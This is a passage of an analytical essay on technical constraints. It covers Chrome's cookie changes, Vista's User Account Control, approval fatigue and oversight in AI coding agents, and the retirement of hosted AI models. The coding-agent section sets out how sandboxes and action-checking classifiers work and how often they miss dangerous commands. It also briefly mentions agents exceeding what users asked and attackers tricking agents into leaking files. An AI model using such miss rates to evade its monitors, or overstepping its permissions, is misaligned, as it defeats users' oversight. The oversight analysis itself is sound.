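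In May 2019 Google announced that Chrome would treat unlabelled cookies as "lax", so a site that needed a cookie in cross-site requests would have to label it "none" and use an encrypted connection. *Same-Site Cookies By Default* (2019), a post on the blog text/plain by a Microsoft Edge engineer, called the change "small in size, and huge in scope."

Developers had about nine months' notice. Chromium Blog's *SameSite Cookie Changes in February 2020* (2020) mentions a reminder in October 2019 and warnings in Chrome's developer tools, though site owners had to open those tools to see them. Google also tested the rule on half the users of Chrome's early test versions. After feedback from users and businesses, it delayed the next stage of testing by one version to let company administrators prepare exemptions for sites that weren't ready. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* records each step.

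Some login systems needed an exception. They send the user to a separate login service, which returns the user to the original site with a POST request, the kind browsers use to submit forms. Under the "lax" setting, the browser would withhold the site's cookie from this request, and the login could fail. Chrome therefore sent an unlabelled cookie with such a request if it was no more than two minutes old. This left a small risk of forged requests, since attackers can send POST requests too. Google called the exception temporary but gave no date for ending it.

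When Chrome 80 came out on 4 February 2020, Google had not yet switched on the cookie restriction. Many developers had expected sites to break that day, and Digiday's *The Rundown* reported that this didn't happen. Google switched the restriction on for a small group of users in the week of 17 February and enlarged the group twice in March. On 3 April it switched the restriction off again for everyone except users of Chrome's test versions.

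Google gave two accounts of why it withdrew the rule. Schuh (2020), in *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes*, wrote that most of the web was prepared for the change, but that Google wanted to protect banking, online groceries, government services and healthcare during the pandemic. Google's Mike West was blunter in an email, which Veditz (2020) of Mozilla, the Firefox developer, quoted in a reply. West wrote that the rule had reached about half of Chrome's ordinary users and that Google had withdrawn it "due to some unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time." The accounts are compatible, because a failed login at an online grocer matters more when people can't go to the shop.

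Neither account gives the number of sites that broke, and Google's rollout log gives no breakage rate. Mozilla was testing the same default on all users of its nightly test version and tracking "a number of sites" that failed. Google resumed on 14 July with the same rule, and Schuh (2020) told developers in *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* that Google's guidance had not changed. By 11 August, Google was extending the rule to everyone on Chrome 80 or later. Companies could keep their exemptions until at least July 2021. Existing Android apps that display web pages inside themselves kept the old behaviour until their developers updated them for Android 12.

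Google could impose this default because complying with it took little work. As AdExchanger's *Chrome is killing cookies but SameSite still needs to be updated* explained, advertising companies could add the label "none" and carry on as normal, so tracking continued. There were complications, such as older browsers that couldn't handle the new label, which forced some sites, including Google's own, to issue every cookie twice. But nobody with a legitimate use for cross-site cookies had to give it up. Sites that did nothing gained protection against forgery, unless they had cookies that needed to cross sites.

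### The plan to remove third-party cookies

Google planned to address tracking separately. In *Building a more private web* (Chromium Blog, January 2020), it said it intended to stop supporting third-party cookies in Chrome within two years. It would do so only once replacement technologies met the needs of users, advertisers and publishers (the websites that sell advertising space) and Google had tools to counter workarounds.

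The replacements, which Google called the Privacy Sandbox, moved work from advertisers' computers into the browser. With Topics, the browser worked out a person's broad interests from recent browsing and told advertisers only a few of them. Protected Audience ran ad auctions inside the browser, so that a shop could advertise to past visitors without tracking them across the web.

Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies from Chrome three times. In June 2021 it moved the date to 2023. A year later it moved the date to the second half of 2024, because companies' most consistent request was for more time to test the replacements, according to Google's *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web* (2022). In April 2024 it moved the date to early 2025. Google's *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024) cited "divergent feedback" and the need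 to give the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) time to examine the test results.

### The regulator's part

The CMA was investigating whether the plan would abuse Google's dominant position in browsers. The CMA (2025) later said it had been concerned that Google might stop rival advertising companies from tracking users while continuing to track them itself. Google might also favour its own advertising business by moving important functions into Chrome, where rivals couldn't inspect them, and leave users little choice about how advertisers used their data.

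In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google. Google had to consult other companies, treat rivals equally when designing the replacements, and limit its own use of data once third-party cookies were gone. Silicon UK's *CMA States “Concerns Remain” After Google’s Cookie U-Turn* reported that Google also agreed not to proceed without the CMA's approval and to apply the approved plan worldwide. The British regulator could therefore effectively block the change to Chrome in every country.

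In January 2024 Google turned off third-party cookies for a random 1% of Chrome users, about 30 million people. Three quarters of the test traffic had Google's replacements for the cookies and the rest had neither, and testers compared both groups with browsers that kept their cookies. The CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) found that publishers earned about 30% less per advert shown, even with the replacements. Google's own test found a loss of 27% for publishers that used its Ad Manager service. The replacements recovered 13 percentage points, so the loss without them would have been about 40%.

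The CMA also estimated that Google would lose less than 10% of its advertising revenue from Search and 10% to 20% from YouTube, because it would be harder to measure whether adverts led to sales. The CMA warned that real results might have been better than the test suggested, because few companies had taken part and Google had since improved the tools. Still, a publisher expecting to lose nearly a third of its income per advert had good reason to object.

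### How the plan ended

On 22 July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. Chavez (2024) wrote in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* that the removal would take significant work and affect everyone in online advertising. Chrome would instead ask each user whether to keep the cookies. The CMA replied that its competition concerns remained. The UK's data protection regulator, which had also overseen the project, was disappointed that the cookies would stay (Law Society of Ireland's *Google’s Chrome shift disappoints regulators* (2024)).

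Nine months later Google also dropped its plan to ask users about third-party cookies. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) cited continuing disagreement in the industry, changes in regulation, and new ways to use AI to protect people. Users can still block third-party cookies in Chrome's settings.

In October 2025 Google retired most of the replacements, including Topics and Protected Audience, partly because of "low levels of adoption" (Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). On the same day the CMA released Google from its commitments. All fifteen companies and groups that had answered its consultation opposed this, several because Google might change its mind again.

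Adoption was low, but Google had helped to cause this. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Use of Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none by early August, well before Google retired it. They conclude that the industry had already lost interest. However, their visits began two months after Google confirmed that third-party cookies would stay, when nobody needed a replacement. Earlier studies they cite found Protected Audience on up to about 25% of sites during intensive testing. Companies apparently tried the replacements while they expected to need them, and stopped once Google no longer planned to remove the cookies.

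### Why Safari and Firefox could do it

Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies since March 2020. Firefox uses a milder method, partitioning, which gives a third party a separate cookie store for each site a person visits. An embedded shopping basket can still keep its contents on one site, but the company that provides it can't link that visit to visits on other sites. When Grib and colleagues repeated their visits with Firefox, about as many sites had partitioned third-party cookies as had ordinary ones in Chrome. Chrome makes partitioning optional. About half of sites now use partitioned cookies there, but most still use ordinary third-party cookies as well.

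Market share explains part of the difference. Malwarebytes' *Google admits it can’t quite quit third-party cookies* puts Chrome's share above 60%. A publisher that earned less from Safari users could still earn the usual amount from Chrome users, but removing the cookies from Chrome too would have affected most of its audience. But market share can't be the whole explanation, because Google imposed the SameSite default through the same browser.

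Apple and Mozilla also had no advertising business on Google's scale across other companies' websites, so restricting cookies in their browsers was less likely to look like an attack on competitors. In 2020 Google argued that such blunt blocking was harmful because it encouraged fingerprinting, in which a site recognises people by the details of their device and browser. The objection was reasonable, but it also suited Google's advertising business.

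### Competing explanations for the failure

The SameSite default and the plan to remove third-party cookies affected many of the same sites and advertising companies, so the number of dependents is a poor explanation by itself for why only the first succeeded. The bigger difference was in the potential losses, because adding a cookie label took some programming time, whereas losing third-party cookies would have cost publishers revenue indefinitely.

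The advertising industry blamed the replacements. The NAI, a trade association for digital advertising companies, said that removing the cookies without equivalent alternatives would have seriously threatened competition (NAI (2024)). The test results support the complaint about quality. But a replacement that hides a person's identity can't do everything that a tracking cookie does, just as Java's safer memory commands couldn't match the speed of skipping checks. By making advertisers' satisfaction a condition for removing the cookies, which Safari and Firefox never did, Google gave the companies that relied on tracking a strong say in when it would end.

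The tests also partly support the CMA's concern that the restriction favoured Google, particularly because Search lost little. However, YouTube's losses were within the range for outside advertising companies, and removing the cookies would have hurt Google's own business of placing adverts on other sites. The CMA wanted Google to resolve the competition problems before removing the cookies, but did not order it to keep them. Those problems became harder to resolve because changes that made the replacements more private could also distort competition.

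Poor replacements and Google's conflict of interest probably combined to stop the change. Publishers and advertisers resisted because they expected losses, and Google's position in both browsers and advertising brought in a regulator, the CMA, with the power to delay it. We can't tell from the evidence whether Google would have gone ahead without the CMA. An AI company could face similar suspicion if it restricted outside agents but not its own. The same concern arises with Google's later rules for agents that read Gmail and Drive.

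The wholesaler could copy the SameSite approach by requiring approval for every message except those from jobs that staff had marked as needing to run unattended. The overnight confirmations would still go out, but staff would have to choose the exceptions carefully, because marking every job would undo the constraint.

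## Approval prompts in Windows Vista and in coding agents

An approval prompt interrupts someone every time it appears, whereas a site owner labels a cookie only once. Microsoft released Windows Vista to businesses in late 2006 and to everyone else in early 2007. Its new User Account Control (UAC) feature asked for permission before a program changed the system. Nearly two decades later, the makers of coding agents, which write and run software for their users, adopted much the same safeguard, and people responded much as they had to UAC.

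### Programs that assumed full control of Windows

Windows had long offered administrator accounts, which could change anything on the computer, and standard accounts, which could not change system settings. Many companies gave their staff standard accounts, but *User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008), a post on Microsoft's Engineering Windows 7 blog, reported that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. One reason was that Windows made the first account an administrator.

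Developers therefore wrote programs that needed those rights, often without meaning to. A program might save its settings in an area meant for the whole system, which worked on the developer's computer and on most customers' computers. Microsoft did this too. Russinovich, a Microsoft engineer, wrote in the 2009 article *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that people using Windows XP needed administrator rights even to look at the time zone setting. Travelling staff whose companies gave them standard accounts could not set their clocks to local time.

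Under UAC, even an administrator's programs started with only a standard user's rights. When a program needed more, Vista dimmed the screen and asked the person to approve or cancel. Standard users had to enter an administrator's password. Installing software, turning off the firewall and opening the list of hardware all triggered the prompt. Each approval covered only one running program, according to Microsoft's documentation.

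Many old programs had problems in Vista because their developers had never separated the few operations that needed full rights from the rest. Some failed in standard accounts, and some triggered an approval prompt every time they started. Vista redirected many attempts to write to system areas into a private copy for each user, so that old programs could run unchanged.

### How developers and users responded to Vista

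In Vista's first several months, people saw a prompt in half of their sessions (from logging on to logging off, up to a day). By August 2008, that share had dropped to 33%, and Fathi's count of the different programs and tasks that caused prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149. Fathi credited developers, who had changed their software so that it no longer requested rights it didn't need. Russinovich wrote that this usually took only minor changes.

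The 78% fall probably overstates how many programs were repaired. People install less software as a computer gets older, and each installer was counted as a separate program, so some of the fall would have happened without any repairs. But Windows' own components rose from 17 to 29 of the 50 most frequent causes of prompts, and Fathi attributed this partly to outside developers' efforts to remove prompts from their own programs.

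Users approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update, so they did not become more careful. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. People often saw a prompt just after starting the task that caused it, and one user complained of being "asked if I want to do what I just told the computer to do." Most approvals may therefore still have been correct.

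The prompts therefore affected developers more than users, which was close to what Microsoft intended. According to Russinovich, the prompt was mainly a convenience. If people had needed to switch accounts for every administrative task, most would have stayed in the administrator account, and developers would have kept writing software that assumed administrator rights.

### What Windows 7 gave up

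Windows 7, released in 2009, kept UAC but by default prompted users only when a program from outside Windows requested full rights. Most of Windows' own components received those rights without a prompt. Microsoft also opened some tasks, such as installing optional updates, to standard users and redesigned the prompts. In a test of the new designs, 83% of participants could explain why a prompt had appeared.

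In *Update on UAC*, DeVaan defended the new default with a test in which half the participants had the old setting and half had the new one. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in 1 in 6.7 sessions under the old setting and 1 in 24 under the new one. Malware infected about the same number of computers in both groups. DeVaan gave neither the number of participants nor the infection rates, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

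Users no longer got a warning when something changed Windows' own settings. Many readers who replied to DeVaan wanted one exception, a prompt before anyone changed the UAC setting itself. The new default also reduced the pressure on Microsoft, whose components had caused about 40% of all prompts. Russinovich argued that prompts had never encouraged Microsoft to improve Windows, but Fathi had written a year earlier that UAC had greatly reduced the number of Windows components with full access.

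Microsoft gave outside developers no such relief. Since Vista's test versions, users had asked for a way to turn off the prompts for programs they used every day. Microsoft refused because it expected developers would then stop fixing their code.

### Coding agents that ask first

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that the company expected its users, mostly programmers, could judge these requests. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more often they have to approve something, appeared "within weeks."

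Users can also avoid the prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that allows a kind of command, or starting the agent in a mode that skips approvals. The option for that mode has "dangerously" in its name, much as Java's maintainers chose a provocative name for their own exemption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that always-allow choices silently widen what the user trusts.

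*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

When users do see a prompt, they nearly always approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives the rate as 93%, and the company's August figure is 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan describes a whole task, while a command may be a single line of code. Users who reject a plan have at least read it, though some presumably reject it because they want a different result, not because they see a danger.

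According to The Decoder, users with roughly 750 sessions of experience let the agent act without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, about twice as often as new users do. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works when the user notices a mistake in time and can undo it.

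For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

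### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to test whether people read the prompts. An outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

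Fatigue explains only part of this result, because about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

Shorter and clearer requests seem to help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. They were also selective. About four in five refused a public post about the user's travels, but only one in eight refused a call to the airport.

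Yan's result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because unwanted actions were far more common in Yan's study and the whole study took about 11 minutes. It does show that people can use prompts when the prompts are few and easy to understand. Letting people set rules in advance worked less well. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions.

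If reviewers tire, asking them less often can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of tiring reviewers, not an experiment on people, but Anthropic's figures roughly illustrate it. Reviewers who see every request may end up catching 5% of dangerous commands. If a filter showed them so few requests that they continued to catch 17% of the dangerous commands they saw, it could pass on just 30% of all dangerous commands and the reviewers would still catch about as many overall (0.30 × 17% ≈ 5%).

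People can therefore resist prompts in a way that Java's maintainers and Google did not face. Organisations that objected to Java's closure could stay on an old version, and advertisers could press for a delay. Someone who objects to an approval prompt only has to keep pressing "yes". The constraint remains in the settings and in the company's policy, but nobody is checking what gets approved. If the wholesaler's clerk has to approve 200 order confirmations every morning, she will probably start approving them in bulk. The next misdirected price list will then go out with her approval on record. The same can happen with Google's later confirmations for agents and with approvals that companies impose after an accident.

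### Confining the agent

One replacement for prompts is a sandbox, in which the operating system prevents the agent from changing files outside set folders or contacting unapproved network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, for example, an attacker could trick the agent into sending out private files. Within these limits the agent works mostly without asking, and Anthropic found that the sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

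A sandbox protects people who aren't paying attention, but it also blocks some legitimate work. *Agent Sandboxing*, an announcement from Cursor, the maker of another coding tool, describes replacing lists of permitted commands with a sandbox that has no network access. Some users' routines then failed. The reply in a forum thread, *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, acknowledges problems with "git push", which sends finished code to a shared server, and suggests a setting that restores the old lists.

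Anthropic went further with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The company did not expect office workers to judge technical commands, so it ran the agent's code inside a separate virtual computer that could access only the folders the user had chosen. Such a boundary would not solve the wholesaler's problem, because the mail assistant has to send messages to outside companies, and the customer who got the wrong price list was presumably an approved recipient.

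### Letting a classifier decide

The other replacement is a classifier, a second AI model that checks actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic introduced one in Claude Code's "auto mode" in March 2026. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Other actions go through a quick filter that errs toward blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

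Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases. The remaining false blocks cause little disruption, because the agent is given the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user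 for approval.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have made almost no difference in that test. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, while business customers initially had to opt in.

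OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines the two replacements. It works freely inside a sandbox, and in Auto-review mode a separate model decides whether it may act outside the sandbox. OpenAI separated the roles because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle. Sessions with Auto-review stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

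Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Yan cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far after ambiguous instructions. Anthropic wrote in March that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

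While auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores users' broadest "always allow" rules, so the classifier can check commands that used to run unchecked. Users have little reason to resist this, because most of their work continues without interruption.

### Why Vista's prompts led to repairs

Vista's prompts led developers to change their programs because they could remove the cause of a prompt, often with a small fix that helped every customer. Microsoft kept up the pressure on developers by refusing to let users exempt individual programs. A coding agent writes its commands as it works, so no outside developer can fix the command that caused a prompt. Users can also exempt commands from prompts, which removes much of the pressure on anyone else to reduce them.

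Makers of coding agents have responded to approval fatigue, sometimes without reducing what an agent can do. Developers who repaired their programs for Vista made them work with fewer rights, and a sandbox similarly restricts an agent. A classifier leaves the agent's access unchanged and replaces the user's approval with an automated check.

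## Retired AI models and the applications built on them

A user who is tired of approval prompts can keep pressing "yes" and carry on working, but nobody can use a hosted model after its provider shuts it down. Retiring a model is not a safety constraint, but the comparison is useful because AI companies usually announce a retirement in advance, with a date and a recommended replacement. If people who depend on a model don't act on a warning that clear, they are unlikely to act on a vaguer one.

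### Warnings in ordinary software

Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger (2012) studied the effects of deprecations across a whole community of Smalltalk programs. According to *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs*, they found that some deprecations affected a large part of the community and that deprecation messages needed improving. Ochoa and colleagues cite a later study by Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2016), which examined 25,357 programs that used popular Java libraries.

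According to Kim's summary in *When the Model Retires* (2026), developers never updated many of the Smalltalk programs after commands were deprecated, and Java developers never updated most of their uses of deprecated commands. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) also notes that many deprecated commands stay in use for years.

Ignoring deprecation warnings was often reasonable, because a deprecated command typically keeps working for at least one more release, and anyone who needs it longer can stay on the old version. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020) reports that maintainers of Java libraries sometimes bring back a removed command. Users of a hosted model have none of these options, so one might expect them to take a deprecation more seriously.

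### How late developers replace a retired model

Kim tested this on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each saved change, called a commit, has a short message describing it. Kim searched for messages that combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Kim then compared these commits with the retirement dates published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to a particular retirement. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so Kim could check whether the developer had acted in time.

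A search like this also finds commits that only mention a model. Two coders independently read 300 of the matched commits and agreed that 62% were real moves away from a retired model. The false matches were more common before the shutdown dates, which made developers seem to move earlier than they did. After correcting for the false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of moves came after the shutdown, compared with 72% in the raw data.

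In the matched data, the median move off a retired model came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the changes made after the shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no more likely to move on time than obscure ones.

The coders classed 40% of real moves after a shutdown as repairs to a live system, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. These labels don't support Kim's abstract, which describes the 82% as changes made after the application had started failing. Some developers may have had a failure and not mentioned it, and some applications were probably not in use. If the 40% holds for the whole set, documented repairs after a shutdown make up about a third of all moves (0.82 × 0.40).

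The search also missed projects that nobody repaired and developers who changed models without naming the old one. A developer who upgrades early because a newer model is better has less reason to write "deprecated" in the message, so the true share of late moves may be lower than 82%.

### What the repairs involved

Most broken applications received an error message that the model did not exist. In about 8% of the real moves, though, the application had hidden the error. Developers often write code that catches errors and substitutes something harmless, such as an apology or an empty result. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another project, an AI analysis feature failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

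In 94% of the projects, developers had to edit the program's code and not just a settings file, which Kim takes to mean that they had written the model's name directly into the code. The typical fix was still small, with two files changed and 14 lines added. The work depended on what the application did:

| Type of application | Share of projects | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Moved after shutdown |
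|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent or other tool use | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Looks up documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Customers who fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples, lose that training when the underlying model is retired. Agents needed about ten times as many new lines of code as applications that only send prompts, yet their developers were just as late. These counts exclude the time spent checking that the new model works. Few developers seem to have spent much time on this, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mention an evaluation or a set of tests.

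Some developers had prepared by routing their requests through an intermediary that can switch between models. Their repairs were fairly small, but 70% were late too. Among 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements, Kim found that 73% of moves were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards. With so few projects, Kim can rule out only a large improvement in punctuality. The median repair time did fall, from 45 days after the shutdown to 22.

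Retirements also drove few customers away. Of the developers who named their new model, 8% went to a different provider and 16% added a second one. Those whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave.

### How much difference notice makes

After correction, 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice. At the other extreme, OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, and only 13% of moves away from it were late.

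Kim fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a quantity such as length of notice. The regression models the odds of a late move, meaning the number of late moves for each one made in time. When 89% of moves are late, the odds are 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8.1. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period was about −1.4, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.4, or 0.38. This lowers them to about 3.1, which corresponds to 75% of moves being late.

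Doubling the notice from 60 days to 120 would therefore still leave three in four developers late. On the same curve, about 63% would be late with half a year's notice, and about half with nine months' notice. When Kim added Google's retirements, using assumed notice periods, the coefficient shrank to −0.95, and doubling a 60-day notice would reduce the late share only to 81%.

Individual retirements fit the curve poorly. The shares below are uncorrected, which is why the Assistants API has 14% and not 13%.

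| Retired model or service | Provider | Days of notice | Moved after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |

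The regression uses well over a thousand commits but only about a dozen retirements. All the short notices came from one company, and Anthropic's customers may differ from OpenAI's in ways other than the notice they got. Across the 13 retirements Kim could compare, the rank correlation between length of notice and lateness was −0.53, which could be chance (p = 0.06). Leaving the Assistants API out of Kim's list weakens the correlation to about −0.3.

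The Assistants API is a poor case to rely on so heavily. Its users had to rewrite part of their programs, whereas most users of a retired model only change a name, and people are more likely to plan for a large job. It also closed on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim collected the data, so many late moves hadn't happened yet. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late changes came within a month of the retirement. If the Assistants API follows the same pattern, its late share will eventually reach about 36%. That is still far below 89%, so a year's notice probably helps, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

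### Firm and movable dates

Google kept changing the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In mid-2025, its cloud documentation listed 5 February 2026. Developers later heard 31 March, and one asked in the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* whether the 1 June date in the documentation was an extension or a mistake. It was an extension, and Google shut the model down on 1 June.

Kim used the postponement as a small natural experiment. From February to July, developers moved away from the model at a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week. The rate dipped slightly after the postponement, from 28.5 to 23.5, and did not jump after the shutdown. By contrast, commits rose to 25 times their usual weekly number in the week after Anthropic shut down each of three models on about 60 days' notice.

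One reading is that developers ignore a date that might move. But there was also no rush after the shutdown, and Kim can't tell whether that is because Google switched the model off gradually or because few of these projects depended on it. Kim also dates the postponement to early March, although Google's release notes announced the 1 June date on 18 February. Each search kept only the first 200 to 300 results, a limit that Kim thinks most likely affected Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it may have flattened a real peak. The evidence against movable dates is therefore suggestive at best.

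Developers have since had more reason to doubt Google's dates. Its documentation first listed 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then changed it to "Not before October 16, 2026". In September, Google announced that it would serve the 2.5 models to existing users until further notice. OpenAI has also reversed a withdrawal. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it restored GPT-4o in ChatGPT after some users asked for more time to adjust.

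### What providers promise

As of late 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised versions and image models, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It can give less notice if safety or compliance concerns require it.

Anthropic used to make stronger promises about how long its models would stay available. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered six months' notice for most models and guaranteed availability for at least a year from launch. Anthropic's current *Model deprecations* offers at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, typically a year after release. Its recent notice periods have been close to the 60-day minimum, with 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on 30 November 2026, and 60 days for Claude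 Opus 4.5.

Google publishes the earliest retirement dates for its generally available models and promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. It also redirects requests for some withdrawn models to newer ones, so applications keep running but on a different model. It did this in March 2026 when it shut down a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and again in October when it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it. On 1 December it announced more deprecations and automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

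Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little because few customers leave after a retirement. This argument leaves out the cost of running old models. Anthropic says it retires them to free capacity for new releases, and Google limited new access to the 2.5 models for a similar reason.

Delivering retirement warnings more reliably would be cheaper. Providers email their customers, but the account may belong to a contractor who has since left, and several developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement from the error message. Kim suggests putting the warning in the model's responses, so that the program using the model receives it. OpenAI now publishes shutdown dates in a form that programs can check, but someone still has to write a program to check them.

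### OpenAI's shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced the largest round of model retirements so far. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the models due to shut down on 23 October, including o1, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as customers' fine-tuned versions of several of them. The notice was slightly longer than the promised six months.

OpenAI's email to customers had to be corrected in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* because it listed a model that was not closing. A developer in the thread pointed out that another listed model had already closed in March. Owners of fine-tuned models objected most strongly. One asked OpenAI to spare models that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting, and another expected to move to other companies' models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. They could not always rebuild their models, because OpenAI was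 also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Since July, organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model have been unable to train a new one, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to.

OpenAI shut down the models in October, on the announced date. Four days later in Brazil, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that applications still calling the retired models needed updating, and that the recommended replacements might differ in their answers, costs and limits. There is no public count of the applications that failed. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the end of the Assistants API in August but has no entry for the October shutdown. Based on Kim's curve, six months' notice would have been too short for more than half of the affected developers.

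OpenAI gave three months' notice for its next round of retirements, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models such as these. On 14 October, nine days before the earlier shutdown, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would close on 14 January 2027. The announcement doesn't cite a safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

Some people affected by a retirement never chose the model themselves. Make, a service for connecting applications without writing code, handled two retirements differently. When OpenAI retired some early versions of GPT-4 in March 2026, Make sent its customers' requests to GPT-4.1 instead. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* told customers that they didn't need to do anything, although the old name might still appear on their screens. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June, Make's *Anthropic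 Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that any automation using them would fail until the customer chose another model. The customers moved to GPT-4.1 avoided an interruption, but they may not know that they are using it or that it will be retired in January.

### Why a new restriction is harder to notice

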